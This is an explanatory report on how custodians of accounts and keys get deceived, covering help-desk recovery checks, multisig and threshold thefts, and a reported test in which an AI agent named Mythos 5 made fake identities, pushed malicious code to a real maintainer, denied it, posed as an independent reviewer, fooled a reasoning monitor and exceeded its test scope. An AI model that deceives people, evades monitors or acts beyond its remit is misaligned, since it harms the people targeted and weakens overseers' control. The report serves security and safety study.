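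An attacker might also pose as IT support and tell the real employee that the help desk will soon call to confirm an update. The agent should therefore ask what the employee requested, rather than whether they approve, and should complete the reset only on the return call. That way, the original caller gets nothing even if the employee says yes.

A callback takes most genuine users a few minutes. If a company handles 10,000 resets a year and each takes ten minutes longer, it needs about 1,670 extra hours of work, or most of one person's year, which would cost very little compared with the losses at Clorox. But a callback doesn't work for users who have lost the phone that holds both their passkey and the number on file, and that is probably one of the most common reasons to call. Those users need a second registered number or one of the slower checks.

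Help desks need a separate procedure for callers who claim to be outside suppliers, since the desk may have no number for them. Mandiant advises ending the call and contacting the supplier through the account manager whose details are on file.

With manager approval, the agent contacts the employee's known manager separately before making the change. An impersonator then has to deceive the manager too, or control the manager's account. Account control is a realistic threat because the BlackFile group has sent ransom messages from hijacked company email and Teams accounts, and could send an approval the same way. The impersonator may also have texted the manager as "Anna" to say she had lost her phone, so the manager's approval adds real evidence only if the manager has spoken to Anna in person or on a number the manager already had. The genuine user has to wait for the manager, possibly all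 night, and the company needs a deputy for managers who are on holiday.

Mandiant recommends a live video call with an identity document as a temporary measure when the risk is high. The caller holds a government document next to their face, and the agent checks that the two match and that the name is in the company's records. An impersonator could use a live face swap, and experiments give little reason to expect the agent to notice. Even without a face swap, an attacker holding a forged card with Anna's name and the attacker's own photograph would pass the check as described, since the agent can hardly examine a hologram through a webcam.

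The agent should therefore also compare the caller with a photograph that the company took when it hired Anna. Mandiant's optional last step, emailing the manager a picture from the call, also helps because the manager knows what Anna looks like, but by then the agent has made the change. The check takes a genuine user about ten minutes, requires them to give up some privacy, and excludes anyone who lost their wallet along with their phone.

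Requiring people to appear in person does the most to remove the advantage of scale. An impersonator has to travel to the office, show their face to people who may know Anna, and risk being arrested there. Doing this at 100 companies costs about 100 times as much as doing it at one, and AI doesn't make the travel cheaper, so Herley's old constraint on attackers applies again.

Some criminals will still show up in person. TechNadu's *UNC3753 Targeted US Law Firms in Vishing Extortion Campaign* reports that people posing as IT technicians tried to enter offices and copy data onto USB drives. Google considers them potentially related to the group that called law firms. They weren't posing as employees who needed a reset, but a company should expect an attacker to visit in person if the prize is large enough. In-person checks also place the heaviest burden on genuine users, since someone who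 works from home 400 kilometres away may lose a day. A company can reduce this burden by letting several local offices do the check.

### Arranging recovery in advance

In all of these checks, an agent has to decide who someone is after the credential is lost. Employees can avoid this by enrolling a second passkey at the start, for example on a small hardware key, and keeping it away from their phone. To use the backup, an impersonator has to steal the key and usually also learn its PIN, and deceiving the help desk doesn't make that easier. The key costs the employee or the company a few tens of dollars, and the employee can log in again as soon as they retrieve it.

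Backup keys reduce the number of difficult calls, even though some people will lose both keys or never enrol the second. Suppose 500 employees a year lose their main device and 90% of them have a working backup. The help desk then has 50 cases left, about one a week, which is few enough to handle each in person.

NIST's login guideline, SP 800-63B-4, recognises several recovery methods:

- codes that the user saved beforehand
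- codes that the service sends to an address it has already verified
- help from contacts whom the user named in advance
- a repeat of the original identity check

To recover an account at the middle assurance level, the user must provide two codes obtained by different methods, provide one code and a remaining login factor, or repeat the identity check. The service must also notify the user of the recovery.

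Under these rules, a caller could not recover an account with just a staff number and a manager's name, which is a large improvement on what Clorox alleges. But people can read recovery codes aloud, so an impersonator who phones the employee and asks for two codes might get both. An account that accepts only passkeys at login can therefore still be phished during recovery. The rules add little inconvenience for genuine users who saved their codes and can find them. Others may have to repeat the identity check, which can take days. The guideline is for US government services, and a private company's help desk need not follow it.

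A waiting period gives the real owner time to object. The help desk accepts the request, notifies the owner through every channel it has, and issues the new credential only after a day or more. An impersonator succeeds only if the owner misses every notice, and the delay is a problem for these attackers because they rely on speed. But according to SecurityWeek, BlackFile's operators delete confirmation messages and alerts from mailboxes they control. A text message and a call to the manager are therefore better than a notice sent only to the account's own email, which the owner may never see.

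The waiting period delays an honest user as long as it delays an attacker. An accountant may manage without email for two days, but a doctor or an on-call engineer can't. One compromise is to restore basic access at once and hold back bulk downloads, payments and administrator rights until the period has passed. Mandiant goes further, advising companies under active attack to temporarily disable all enrolment of new devices, which also locks out anyone who replaces their phone during that time.

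For ordinary staff, a sensible minimum would be a backup key plus a callback, with an in-person identity check if both fail. The company should not allow phone recovery for an administrator who can reset other people's accounts, because one mistake can give an attacker access to every other account.

### An AI at the help desk

A company might hope to solve the problem by replacing the human agent with software that doesn't get tired or want to be liked. Meta tried something similar in March, when it switched on an AI support assistant for account recovery on every Facebook and Instagram account, with no way to opt out, according to Techlicious. A post quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre shows that Meta had advertised that the system could help prevent account takeovers.

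Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video that hackers circulated at the end of May, showing how to take over an Instagram account with the assistant's help. The attacker asked the assistant to link the account to a new email address, and the assistant sent that address a one-time code, which allowed a password reset. Hackers defaced accounts that weekend, including the Obama White House's. According to Meta's breach notice, published by the Maine Attorney General, the breach began on 17 April and affected 20,225 people. Meta discovered it on 31 May, so it affected an average of about 460 people a day.

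Meta disputes that anyone outwitted the AI, saying the recovery tool worked as intended and blaming a bug in separate code, CyberInsider reports. The bug let hackers have reset links sent to any address without verification, according to The Decoder. If so, the attack relied more on a missing check than on persuasion. Still, a human agent might have questioned why the White House was changing its email address. The system confirmed the request through a channel that the requester had supplied, which is the design error a callback is meant to prevent.

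The hackers said the method failed on accounts with any form of MFA, even codes sent by text message. The assistant could replace a password but apparently could not remove a second factor, whereas many human help desks can do both in one call.

An AI custodian's judgement can depend heavily on its instructions. In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, Litvak (2026) had 11 language models decide whether to follow the links in 2,000 synthetic emails, half of them ordinary phishing meant to deceive people, under ten sets of standing instructions. GPT-4o-mini let through fewer than 1% of the phishing emails when its instructions put security first, and 97% when they stressed efficiency. A company that tells its support assistant to resolve requests quickly may likewise make it easier to deceive.

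With more careful instructions, Litvak had the models check whether the sender's domain matched the link's. The best version caught 93.7% of the phishing and wrongly blocked 3.8% of legitimate mail. When an attacker registered one domain and used it for both the sender address and the link, detection fell by up to half. The models had followed the instruction, and many cited the matching domains as evidence that the email was genuine. Stronger models may judge better than GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, but their checks would still be unreliable if they depended on facts the attacker controls.

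An AI help desk can also spread one failure more widely, because copies of a model with the same instructions tend to make the same mistake. An attacker who finds a pretext that works can use it on thousands of accounts before anyone notices. Human agents differ in mood and experience, so a pretext that works on one may fail on the next. However, one correction fixes every copy of the model at once, whereas retraining a human help desk takes months and may not work.

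Software has an advantage if the company has separate code, rather than the assistant, control account changes. The assistant can explain the user's options, while the code sends reset links only to addresses verified before the conversation began. The code also blocks the removal of a passkey without a backup key or a completed in-person check. The model then has no permission that an attacker could manipulate it into misusing. A company can impose the same limits on human agents by removing the button that lets them skip the check.

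## Does requiring several key holders solve the problem?

Some decisions are too unusual to leave to fixed code, so somebody has to be able to approve them. An organisation can avoid relying on one person by requiring approval from *k* out of *n* custodians. British banks tried this in the early 1990s with two printed halves of a key, but branch managers gave both halves to an engineer. Cryptography enforces the split far better than paper did, but it can't stop an attacker from deceiving several custodians with the same story.

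### How to split a key

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a simple method of secret sharing in 1979. Suppose the secret is the number 7, and any two of three custodians should be able to recover it. The owner picks a random line that has the value 7 at *x* = 0, such as

*f*(*x*) = 7 + 3*x*

and gives each custodian one point on it: *f*(1) = 10, *f*(2) = 13 and *f*(3) = 16. Any two points determine the line, and the line gives the secret. A single point reveals nothing, because for every possible secret there is exactly one line that passes through both. For a threshold of three the owner uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine, and for a threshold of *k* a polynomial of degree *k* − 1. Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number, which keeps every secret equally likely.

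This guarantee is stronger than that of most encryption because it doesn't depend on any problem being hard to solve. An attacker with *k* − 1 shares and unlimited computing power still learns nothing about the secret, so discoveries like those of December 2026 can't weaken it.

To use the secret, however, someone has to combine *k* shares on one computer, and whoever controls that computer then has the whole secret. A threshold signature avoids this by having each custodian's device use its share to compute part of a signature. Any *k* parts combine into a valid signature without the whole key ever existing in one place. Fewer than *k* shares can't sign anything, provided the signature scheme is secure. Many cryptocurrency wallets get a similar effect from a multi-signature rule, or multisig. Each custodian has their own complete key, and the program that controls the money acts only when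 *k* of them have signed.

The mathematics limits what anyone can do with fewer than *k* shares, but it doesn't prevent one company from holding *k* shares, or *k* honest custodians from approving something they have misunderstood.

### The odds with five custodians

Suppose an attacker tries to deceive five custodians and succeeds with each with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The chance of deceiving exactly *j* of them is

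C(5, *j*) × 0.1ʲ × 0.9⁵⁻ʲ

where C(5, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* people out of five. To forge an approval, the attacker has to deceive at least *k*. The attacker may instead want to block a genuine action, for example by convincing custodians that a real request is fake. That takes *n* − *k* + 1 of them, because fewer than *k* are then left to approve it.

| Rule | Needed to forge | Chance of forging | Needed to block | Chance of blocking |
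|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-5 | 1 | 41% | 5 | 0.001% |
| 2-of-5 | 2 | 8.1% | 4 | 0.05% |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 0.9% | 3 | 0.9% |
| 4-of-5 | 4 | 0.05% | 2 | 8.1% |
| 5-of-5 | 5 | 0.001% | 1 | 41% |

Raising *k* makes forging harder and blocking easier. A company protecting a large payment will usually worry more about forgery, since a blocked payment can be sent the next day. For an emergency stop, blocking may be the greater danger.

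The figures depend heavily on setting *p* at 0.1. When *p* is small, the chance of forging is roughly proportional to *p*ᵏ, so a quorum also magnifies the effect of any improvement in the attacker's skill. If AI matched the Braunschweig expert's 24% and custodians were as easy to fool as university staff, the chance of forging under 3-of-5 would rise from 0.9% to 9.3%, about elevenfold.

### Three signatures, one false screen

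The table also assumes that deceiving one custodian does nothing to deceive the next. Suppose instead that a single false display or message fools everyone at once with probability *c*, and that otherwise the custodians are independent. Then

P(forgery) = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *P*ₖ

where *P*ₖ is the chance of forging from the table. The result can never fall below *c*, however many signers there are. With *c* = 2%, forgery has a chance of 2.8% under 3-of-5 and 2.0% under 5-of-5, and requiring 100 signatures out of 100 would still leave it at 2.0%. Going from three signers to five would therefore gain very little, while letting a single deceived custodian block everything.

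Requiring several key holders did not prevent the theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. On 21 February 2025, Bybit staff approved what looked like a routine transfer from a cold wallet, a reserve whose keys the exchange kept away from everyday payments. The wallet required signatures from three of six key holders, according to Curvegrid's *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack* (2025). Three gave valid signatures, and the thieves took more than $1.4 billion.

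Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstruct the method from the attackers' code. Bybit's signers used a web page run by Safe{Wallet}, a supplier of multisig wallets. The attackers, a North Korean state group, had got into the computer of a Safe{Wallet} developer and changed the page's code. They did this through social engineering, according to a report cited in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*. The page still worked normally for other customers, but for Bybit's signers it did the following:

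1. It displayed the transfer that the signer expected.
2. When the signer approved, it sent a different instruction to the signing device.
3. Once the device had signed, it put the original details back, so that the next signer also saw a routine transfer.

The substituted instruction looked like a transfer of zero tokens, but it replaced the program that ran the wallet with one the attackers controlled. They then needed no further signatures and emptied the wallet within 13 Ethereum blocks, or about two and a half minutes.

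Rivas and colleagues had to infer what appeared on the signers' screens, but the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* also describes a display showing a legitimate-looking transfer to the intended destination. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) notes that all the signers used the same compromised page. The six key holders had only one source of information about what they were signing, so *c* was close to the chance of corrupting that page.

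The signers had a second screen, on their signing devices, but it may not have helped much. Some devices show only a code that people can't interpret. On a better device, the main visible difference would have been an operation type of 1 instead of the usual 0, next to a long string of unreadable data. Bybit had approved a legitimate instruction of the same type in January, so even a signer who noticed the 1 might have thought it was normal.

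### Five keys and one job offer

Three years earlier, thieves had got past a 5-of-9 rule on Ronin, the network behind the online game Axie Infinity, by deceiving a single employee. Players moved money between Ronin and Ethereum through a "bridge". Nine computers called validators each held a key, and a withdrawal needed five signatures. The game's developer, Sky Mavis, ran four of the nine.

The Block reports that a Sky Mavis engineer went through several rounds of interviews with a fake company, then received a generous job offer in a PDF that contained spyware. The attackers used the spyware to reach Sky Mavis's four validators. According to Ronin's *Back to Building* (2022), they got the fifth signature they needed through the Axie DAO, a separate organisation that ran one validator. In November 2021 the DAO had allowed Sky Mavis to sign on its behalf to cope with a rush of users. The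 arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission. In March 2022 the attackers used it to take about $625 million, and Sky Mavis didn't notice for six days.

If the nine keys had belonged to nine independent people, each with a 10% chance of being fooled, the attacker would have had about a 0.09% chance of getting five. In practice, fooling one well-placed employee was enough. In response, Sky Mavis planned to increase the number of validators to 21 and eventually to more than 100. Adding validators helps if many organisations run them on separate systems, but not if one intruder can reach them all.

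### Six months of friendship for two signatures

Drift, a cryptocurrency trading platform, lost about $285 million on 1 April 2026 in the clearest recent case of attackers targeting the people behind a multisig. A Security Council of five signers controlled its administration. According to BlockSec, the attacker used phishing or misleading signing requests to get two of them to sign harmful instructions in advance, which was enough to take over.

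Drift (2026) describes how the attackers gained access. In autumn 2025, people introduced themselves at a conference as a trading firm that wanted to use the platform. Over the next six months they met Drift's contributors in person in several countries, asked well-informed questions and deposited more than $1 million of their own money. They also shared software, as trading firms normally do. One contributor may have infected a computer by opening the group's code, and another installed an app that the group said was its wallet. Drift later said that Mandiant had conclusively attributed the theft to a North Korean group, although the people at the conferences were not North Korean.

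These findings about the computers were preliminary, so it isn't certain whether the two signers approved a false description, as at Bybit, or malware on their devices contributed. Either way, six months of personal attention makes *p* = 0.1 look far too low. If each signer had a 50% chance of being fooled, a 2-of-5 rule would fail 81% of the time and a 3-of-5 rule 50% of the time. Meeting in person didn't help because it only established that the people the signers met were real, and the lie was about whom those people worked for.

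The attackers could also deceive the two signers on different days. Transactions on Solana, the blockchain Drift uses, normally expire within a couple of minutes, but a feature called a durable nonce keeps a signed transaction valid until someone submits it. The attackers collected the signatures, waited, then used them in quick succession. If approvals had expired after an hour, the attackers would have had to deceive both signers within that hour.

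### When the signers are machines

The Bybit theft was the largest until 29 October 2026, when attackers took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's biggest cryptocurrency exchange. They had reached its engineers' computers through a fake job interview and tampered software, according to The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026). Binance had split its wallet keys using multi-party computation, a family of techniques that includes threshold signing. Onchain Diary's *Binance Hack* explains that the attackers didn't need to steal a key because they could send their transactions through the company's own signing service.

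No human signer was deceived in this theft, because these wallets pay customers automatically around the clock. Donnelly (2026), in *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened*, counts more than 31 million transactions by the main wallet involved, far too many for people to approve. But machines that sign whatever one service sends them amount to a single custodian, however many pieces the key is split into. Splitting the key also hampered the defence. The attackers had obtained a standing right to move money from one wallet, and no single key could cancel it, so Binance had to devise a procedure during the theft.

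A software flaw common to all the key holders' machines can also let an attacker steal enough key shares to sign. On 21 November, Chainflip, a service for exchanging cryptocurrencies, lost about $12.6 million. By its account, retold in Onchain Diary's *Chainflip*, an attacker exploited a bug in a networking library that all its validators used, copied the key shares from enough of them, and produced valid signatures without the network's involvement. The attacker didn't need to fool anyone, and keeping the shares on separate machines didn't prevent the theft because every machine had the same bug.

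### A key that people sign with in public

The key at the root of the internet's naming system has a very different kind of quorum. The Domain Name System translates names such as bank.example into numerical addresses. Signatures called DNSSEC let software check that nobody altered the answer on the way, and the chain of signatures begins with one root key. An affiliate of ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, keeps that key in tamper-resistant devices. The devices are never connected to a network, as APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025) explains, and people use them only at a formal ceremony.

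IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven "crypto officers" to activate a device and to stay in the room while it is on. The officers come from separate organisations with no ties to ICANN or to Verisign, which maintains the root zone (the list the key protects). Each officer has a metal key to a safe deposit box in the facility, and the boxes hold the smartcards. The policy publishes the cards' PIN, 11223344, so an impersonator gains nothing by persuading an officer to reveal it. The protection comes from the locked boxes and the need for officers to open them in person.

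A separate scheme splits a backup key into seven shares, any five of which can restore it, so the key can still be recovered if two shares are lost.

IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2020) counts at least seven people in four roles for reaching and activating a device. An administrator and a witness open the room, two controllers open the safes, and three officers open their boxes. The designers wanted the chance of a dishonest group to be below one in a million if 5% of trusted people are dishonest. The chance that at least three of seven officers are dishonest is about 0.38%, and for at least one of the two people eligible for each controller's job it is 9.75%. With one administrator and one witness, the total is

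0.0038 × 0.0975² × 0.05² ≈ 0.00000009

or about one in 11 million. This calculation also assumes independence. That is more reasonable for dishonesty than for deception, since a false document or a doctored computer could mislead all seven people at once.

The ceremony's other rules make such a shared deception harder. Verisign prepares the signing request a month or two in advance, according to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023). The operators must check the request's keys against the previous set or confirm them out of band with recognised Verisign representatives. The root key may sign only one type of record, and each signature is valid for at most 21 days.

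IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) documents the ceremony in El Segundo, California, on 12 August. It provides the script, footage from three cameras, the signing logs and a copy of the signing computer's operating system with its hash, so outsiders can compare what happened with what should have happened. Everyone in the room still depends on the same signing computer, so a flaw that every reviewer of its software missed could mislead them all. The footage would help people find such a failure afterwards, but wouldn't prevent it.

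Requiring several key holders makes the process slow. The policy requires only that the operators be able to hold a ceremony at 30 days' notice, which would be too slow for making payments to customers or stopping a fire. Planning ahead makes up for some of the delay. The August logs include signatures for making a planned change of the root key and for postponing or reversing it, so the operators could change course without an emergency ceremony. This is a good design for decisions that are rare, predictable and important enough to justify a day of several people's time.

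### Making approvals independent again

Most organisations can't hold a public ceremony for every approval, but they can use parts of one. Choosing custodians with different employers removes some shared weaknesses, such as a common IT department or a boss whom an attacker can impersonate. This would have made the Ronin theft much harder, provided nobody kept a right to sign for somebody else. It wouldn't have helped at Bybit, because signers from six different companies would still have looked at the same false page.

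Separate channels also offer limited protection when one deceived person sends every message. For example, if a deceived finance director sends a request to three signers by email, telephone and chat, all three receive the same false story. Each signer needs to check the request against something the director didn't supply, such as the contract or the payee's number on file.

An independent display would have addressed the cause of the Bybit theft most directly. The *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* (2026), which compares the Ronin, Bybit and Drift thefts, concludes "Never trust a single signing UI" (user interface). The second display must decode the instruction itself, with different software, and show it in words the signer understands. Rivas and colleagues suggest that Bybit could have made this easier by using a simpler wallet program that allowed only ordinary transfers. Custodians should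 also get their devices from different suppliers. White, in *At least $86 million stolen via tampered Ledger hardware wallets*, describes thefts from more than 300 signing devices that appear to have come through one reseller. At least one device contained an added chip that could send its secrets to the thieves, so five custodians who all bought from that reseller might have lost all five keys.

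A spending limit reduces how much money a shared deception can cost, though it doesn't restore the signers' independence. If the wallet refuses to pay out more than 1% of its balance a day, an attacker who fools every signer can take only 1% that day. The limit has to cover every kind of instruction, because the one signed at Bybit transferred control of the wallet and nominally moved no money. The same signers also must not be able to change the limit. At Drift, the attackers used their new administrative powers to loosen the withdrawal limits before taking the money. Rivas and colleagues propose a separate service that checks each signed transaction against fixed rules, which would help as long as the people who can approve payments can't also change the rules.

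A time delay gives custodians a second chance to notice the deception. Drift's council could make changes without a delay, and the thieves at Bybit finished within minutes. But a delay only helps if somebody checks the pending action through a different system. A day's delay wouldn't have saved Ronin, which took six days to notice the theft. At Chainflip, an automatic warning appeared eight minutes after the first theft, but nobody raised the alarm for another 52 minutes because the monitor was still being tested and had a history of false alarms. The attacker emptied the Ethereum vault during that time.

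Suppose a 3-of-5 quorum has the 2.8% chance of forgery calculated above, and all five custodians then get a day to review the action on a separate display. If each independently overlooks the fraud half the time and any one of them can cancel, all five miss it about 3% of the time, which reduces the chance of a successful forgery to about 0.09%. If they review it on the original false page instead, they see the same routine transfer again and the chance stays at 2.8%.

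Attackers can abuse the power to cancel. If any one of the five custodians can cancel an action, an attacker can block a genuine action by fooling just one of them. At *p* = 0.1, the chance of that is 41%. If cancelling takes two custodians, the chance falls to 8.1%, but the chance of a successful forgery rises to about 0.5%.

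## Have AI systems themselves tried to deceive the people who guard a system?

People seem to have planned all the thefts described so far, even when they used AI tools. In July 2026, however, an AI agent tried to deceive a custodian without anyone telling it to. The custodian was the maintainer of an open-source project, who decides which changes from outsiders go into its code.

### False identities on GitHub

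The agent was taking a hacking test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in which it had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff ran the test 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

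In the gravest case, Mythos 5 searched GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and apparently mistook an unrelated project for part of its task. It then proposed a change containing malicious code. Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes AISI's technical annex, which says the agent emailed both maintainers under invented names. When someone warned publicly that the change contained malware, the agent denied it, then used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer who had found nothing wrong. Its reasoning shows that it delayed this second message "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* that it also protested, "I don't think your warning is fair". Later it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity.

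The maintainer refused the change. A suspicious member of the public ran the code, but only in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but judged that some attempts had come close and that the outcome depended "on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". The effort lasted about 34 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). It ended after a general security alarm picked up unusual traffic from AISI's own systems.

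Most of the 19 actions were part of one agent's sustained effort rather than separate decisions to misbehave, so counting runs is more informative. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35, and the other five models in none of 44. The nine runs were not fully independent, because one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

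### How much did the test conditions contribute?

AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' cyber filters, which normally block hacking attempts, and had not told the agents to avoid social engineering. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look unsolvable to the agent unless it went beyond its intended scope. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets in this setting.

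These conditions are a good reason not to expect the same behaviour from the models the public uses. They explain how the agent could reach real people better than they explain why it lied to them, since nobody had asked it to invent a reviewer. The faulty instructions are only part of the explanation, because AISI saw similar behaviour in runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

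Anthropic first said the incident showed the need for a wider discussion of how to test capable agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). In October, after studying the transcripts, the company called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). OpenAI confirmed AISI's findings, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*. The law firm Pinsent Masons mentions commentators who suspected a stunt to show off the developers' models, which seems unlikely because AISI is a government body and was disclosing its own lapse.

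AISI also planned an independent review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. AISI was still arranging METR's access to the transcripts when it published its own follow-up in the autumn, and METR does not appear to have published any findings on this incident yet.

### Did the model think the maintainer was real?

In August, AISI could not say when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. This affects how to judge the model, because a security exercise can include invented people for the attacker to fool. If the agent thought the maintainer was one of them, it made a serious mistake about its surroundings, but knowingly deceiving a real person would be worse.

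The model's own statements cannot settle the question. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude models had attacked real targets in three other tests, apparently because they believed the targets were simulated. Anthropic later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, therefore varied the evidence that the maintainer was real and observed what the model did. Long-running agents periodically summarise their progress and continue from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted its malicious code and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let Mythos 5 continue in a simulation without internet access.

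With all 16 statements included, the model continued the attack in all 25 runs, but when the researchers asked it directly, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When they added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it continued in only three of 25 runs. The direct prohibition had far more effect than evidence of harm, although with so few runs, the true failure rate under the prohibition could be from 3% to 31%.

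Järviniemi and colleagues think the model used "motivated reasoning", favouring conclusions that let it finish the task. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human developers use such files too. It also argued that the test must be solvable, so the maintainer must be part of it. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They suspect that training rewarded this kind of reasoning, but they didn't have enough information about Anthropic's training to check.

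It is much clearer that the agent tried to mislead whoever was reading, because timing a second account's message to look independent makes sense only as an attempt to create a false impression. The maintainer received the same messages whatever the model believed about the maintainer, so a defence against such messages should not depend on the sender's beliefs.

Biased reasoning can also mislead software that watches for misconduct. In another test, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Anthropic later tried a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the fact to look for sabotage and recklessness. It would have missed the incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the surroundings were simulated. A help desk makes much the same mistake when it calls back on a number the caller supplied. Anthropic's newer live monitors, which can block an action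 before it happens, reliably caught such behaviour.

### Other models in simulated tests

To test whether the incident was a fluke, Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated security challenges. Each challenge began with a summary of earlier failed attempts, and the researchers counted how often the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider such as an open-source maintainer.

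| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
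| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, mostly because it identified practical obstacles. A more capable model with the same tendencies might go further.

Only some of the attacks involved deceiving a person. The researchers report that Opus 4.8 created a fake identity in 27% of runs and influenced a simulated human reviewer in 6%. Those figures might have been higher if the model had run out of room for its long reasoning less often.

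The newer Anthropic models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected more often that somebody was testing their alignment, meaning whether they behave as their developers intend. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. The newer models may therefore have done better partly because they were better at recognizing tests. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning stated that the results it was receiving were fabricated, so it may behave differently when it thinks its actions have real effects. The rates are good evidence that the July conduct was not unique to one model or company, but they don't predict how often agents will deceive people in ordinary work.

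### What took years in the xz Utils case

People had already used fake identities to pressure an open-source maintainer, with far more success. For years, an unpaid volunteer named Lasse Collin did most of the work on xz Utils, a set of compression tools included in most versions of the Linux operating system. In late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful improvements. In 2022, other accounts, which many investigators believe belonged to the same operation, complained about slow progress and urged Collin to accept help. Collin mentioned long-term mental health problems and gradually gave Jia Tan more responsibility.

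In February 2024, Jia Tan released a version with a hidden back door that could have let its owner take control of many Linux servers. By late March, it had reached test versions of several Linux systems. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, then found it while investigating why logins were taking about half a second longer than usual. Nobody has publicly established who was behind Jia Tan, though many experts suspect a state.

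The July agent reproduced the most visible part of this operation by using several seemingly independent identities to press a maintainer to act. But it had no record of honest work, and a stranger soon recognised its code as malware. Jia Tan spent about a year and a half earning the right to publish releases, and by the end didn't need anyone else to approve the malicious code. The targets also differed greatly in reach, since xz Utils was on a vast number of computers and each release of the project in the AISI case had only a few downloads.

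The people behind Jia Tan took well over a year to win over one maintainer. An agent might keep up many such relationships at once, which would remove the limit on scale that Herley described. Suppose one maintainer in 100 would eventually trust a false contributor. An operation that approached 100 maintainers would then have about a 63% chance of winning over at least one. No one has shown that an agent can keep up a false identity for months without giving itself away, but the AISI agents that reused an earlier agent's accounts showed that an identity can outlast a single run.

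Projects can defend themselves without judging whether a contributor is human. They can require a second, established maintainer to review every release and have independent machines build each release from the published source. Neither measure is foolproof, since both reviewers may miss well-hidden code, and many small projects have only one maintainer.

### The AI-box games

People worried that an AI might talk its way past a human guard long before these incidents. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, began testing the idea in role-plays. He played an AI confined to a computer, and a volunteer played the gatekeeper who could let it out. They typed messages for at least two hours, and the gatekeeper could win simply by continuing to refuse. Yudkowsky reported winning the first two games. He later played three more for higher stakes and won one.

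Three wins in five games are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 15% to 95%. The players also agreed to keep the conversations secret, so nobody else can check what persuaded the gatekeepers or whether it would work on someone doing a real job. The gatekeepers were volunteers who knew that giving in would release nothing. Yudkowsky was also a human playing an AI, so his results can't measure what an AI would achieve. The games did show that some people who expected to hold out gave in, which is a reason to run proper experiments. AISI's secret-keeping games, with 16,000 players, are much closer to a proper experiment.

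The games also assumed that the gatekeeper knows they are talking to an AI and what it is trying to achieve. The July agent, however, posed as human contributors and hid its purpose. An instruction never to let an AI persuade them would not have helped a maintainer who thought two people were discussing a bug fix.

In Yudkowsky's scenario the AI wants to be free, but the July agent was trying to complete an assigned task, and it deceived people because changing their code seemed like a way to do that. AISI terminated every run within an hour of the alert, and it reports that no agent tried to break out of the test environment or attack its systems. No model resisted shutdown in this incident, but that doesn't show that Mythos 5 would accept one, because nothing in AISI's account suggests that the agents knew their runs were about to end. An agent that lies to a reviewer who stands in the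 way of its task might also lie to an engineer who is about to stop it, but an engineer with direct control of the machines can stop it without its cooperation.

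## Where can an AI system be shut down, and who holds each control?

The machines that run an AI agent often belong to several companies. In a typical agent, the model runs on specialised processors in a data centre and produces text. A separate program, often on another company's server, sends the model instructions and carries out the actions specified in its replies, such as sending an email or placing an order. The program needs one access key for the model and others for the email system, the shop and anything else it uses.

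A control point is anything someone can use to stop an AI system, such as a credential, a cloud account or a power supply. Stopping one part can leave the rest running. As Perez explains in *The Law of Stop* (2026), if the provider stops the model, the program may still carry out instructions it has already received. If the operator shuts down the program, the model still runs for everyone else. No control point can recall an email or undo an order the agent has already sent.

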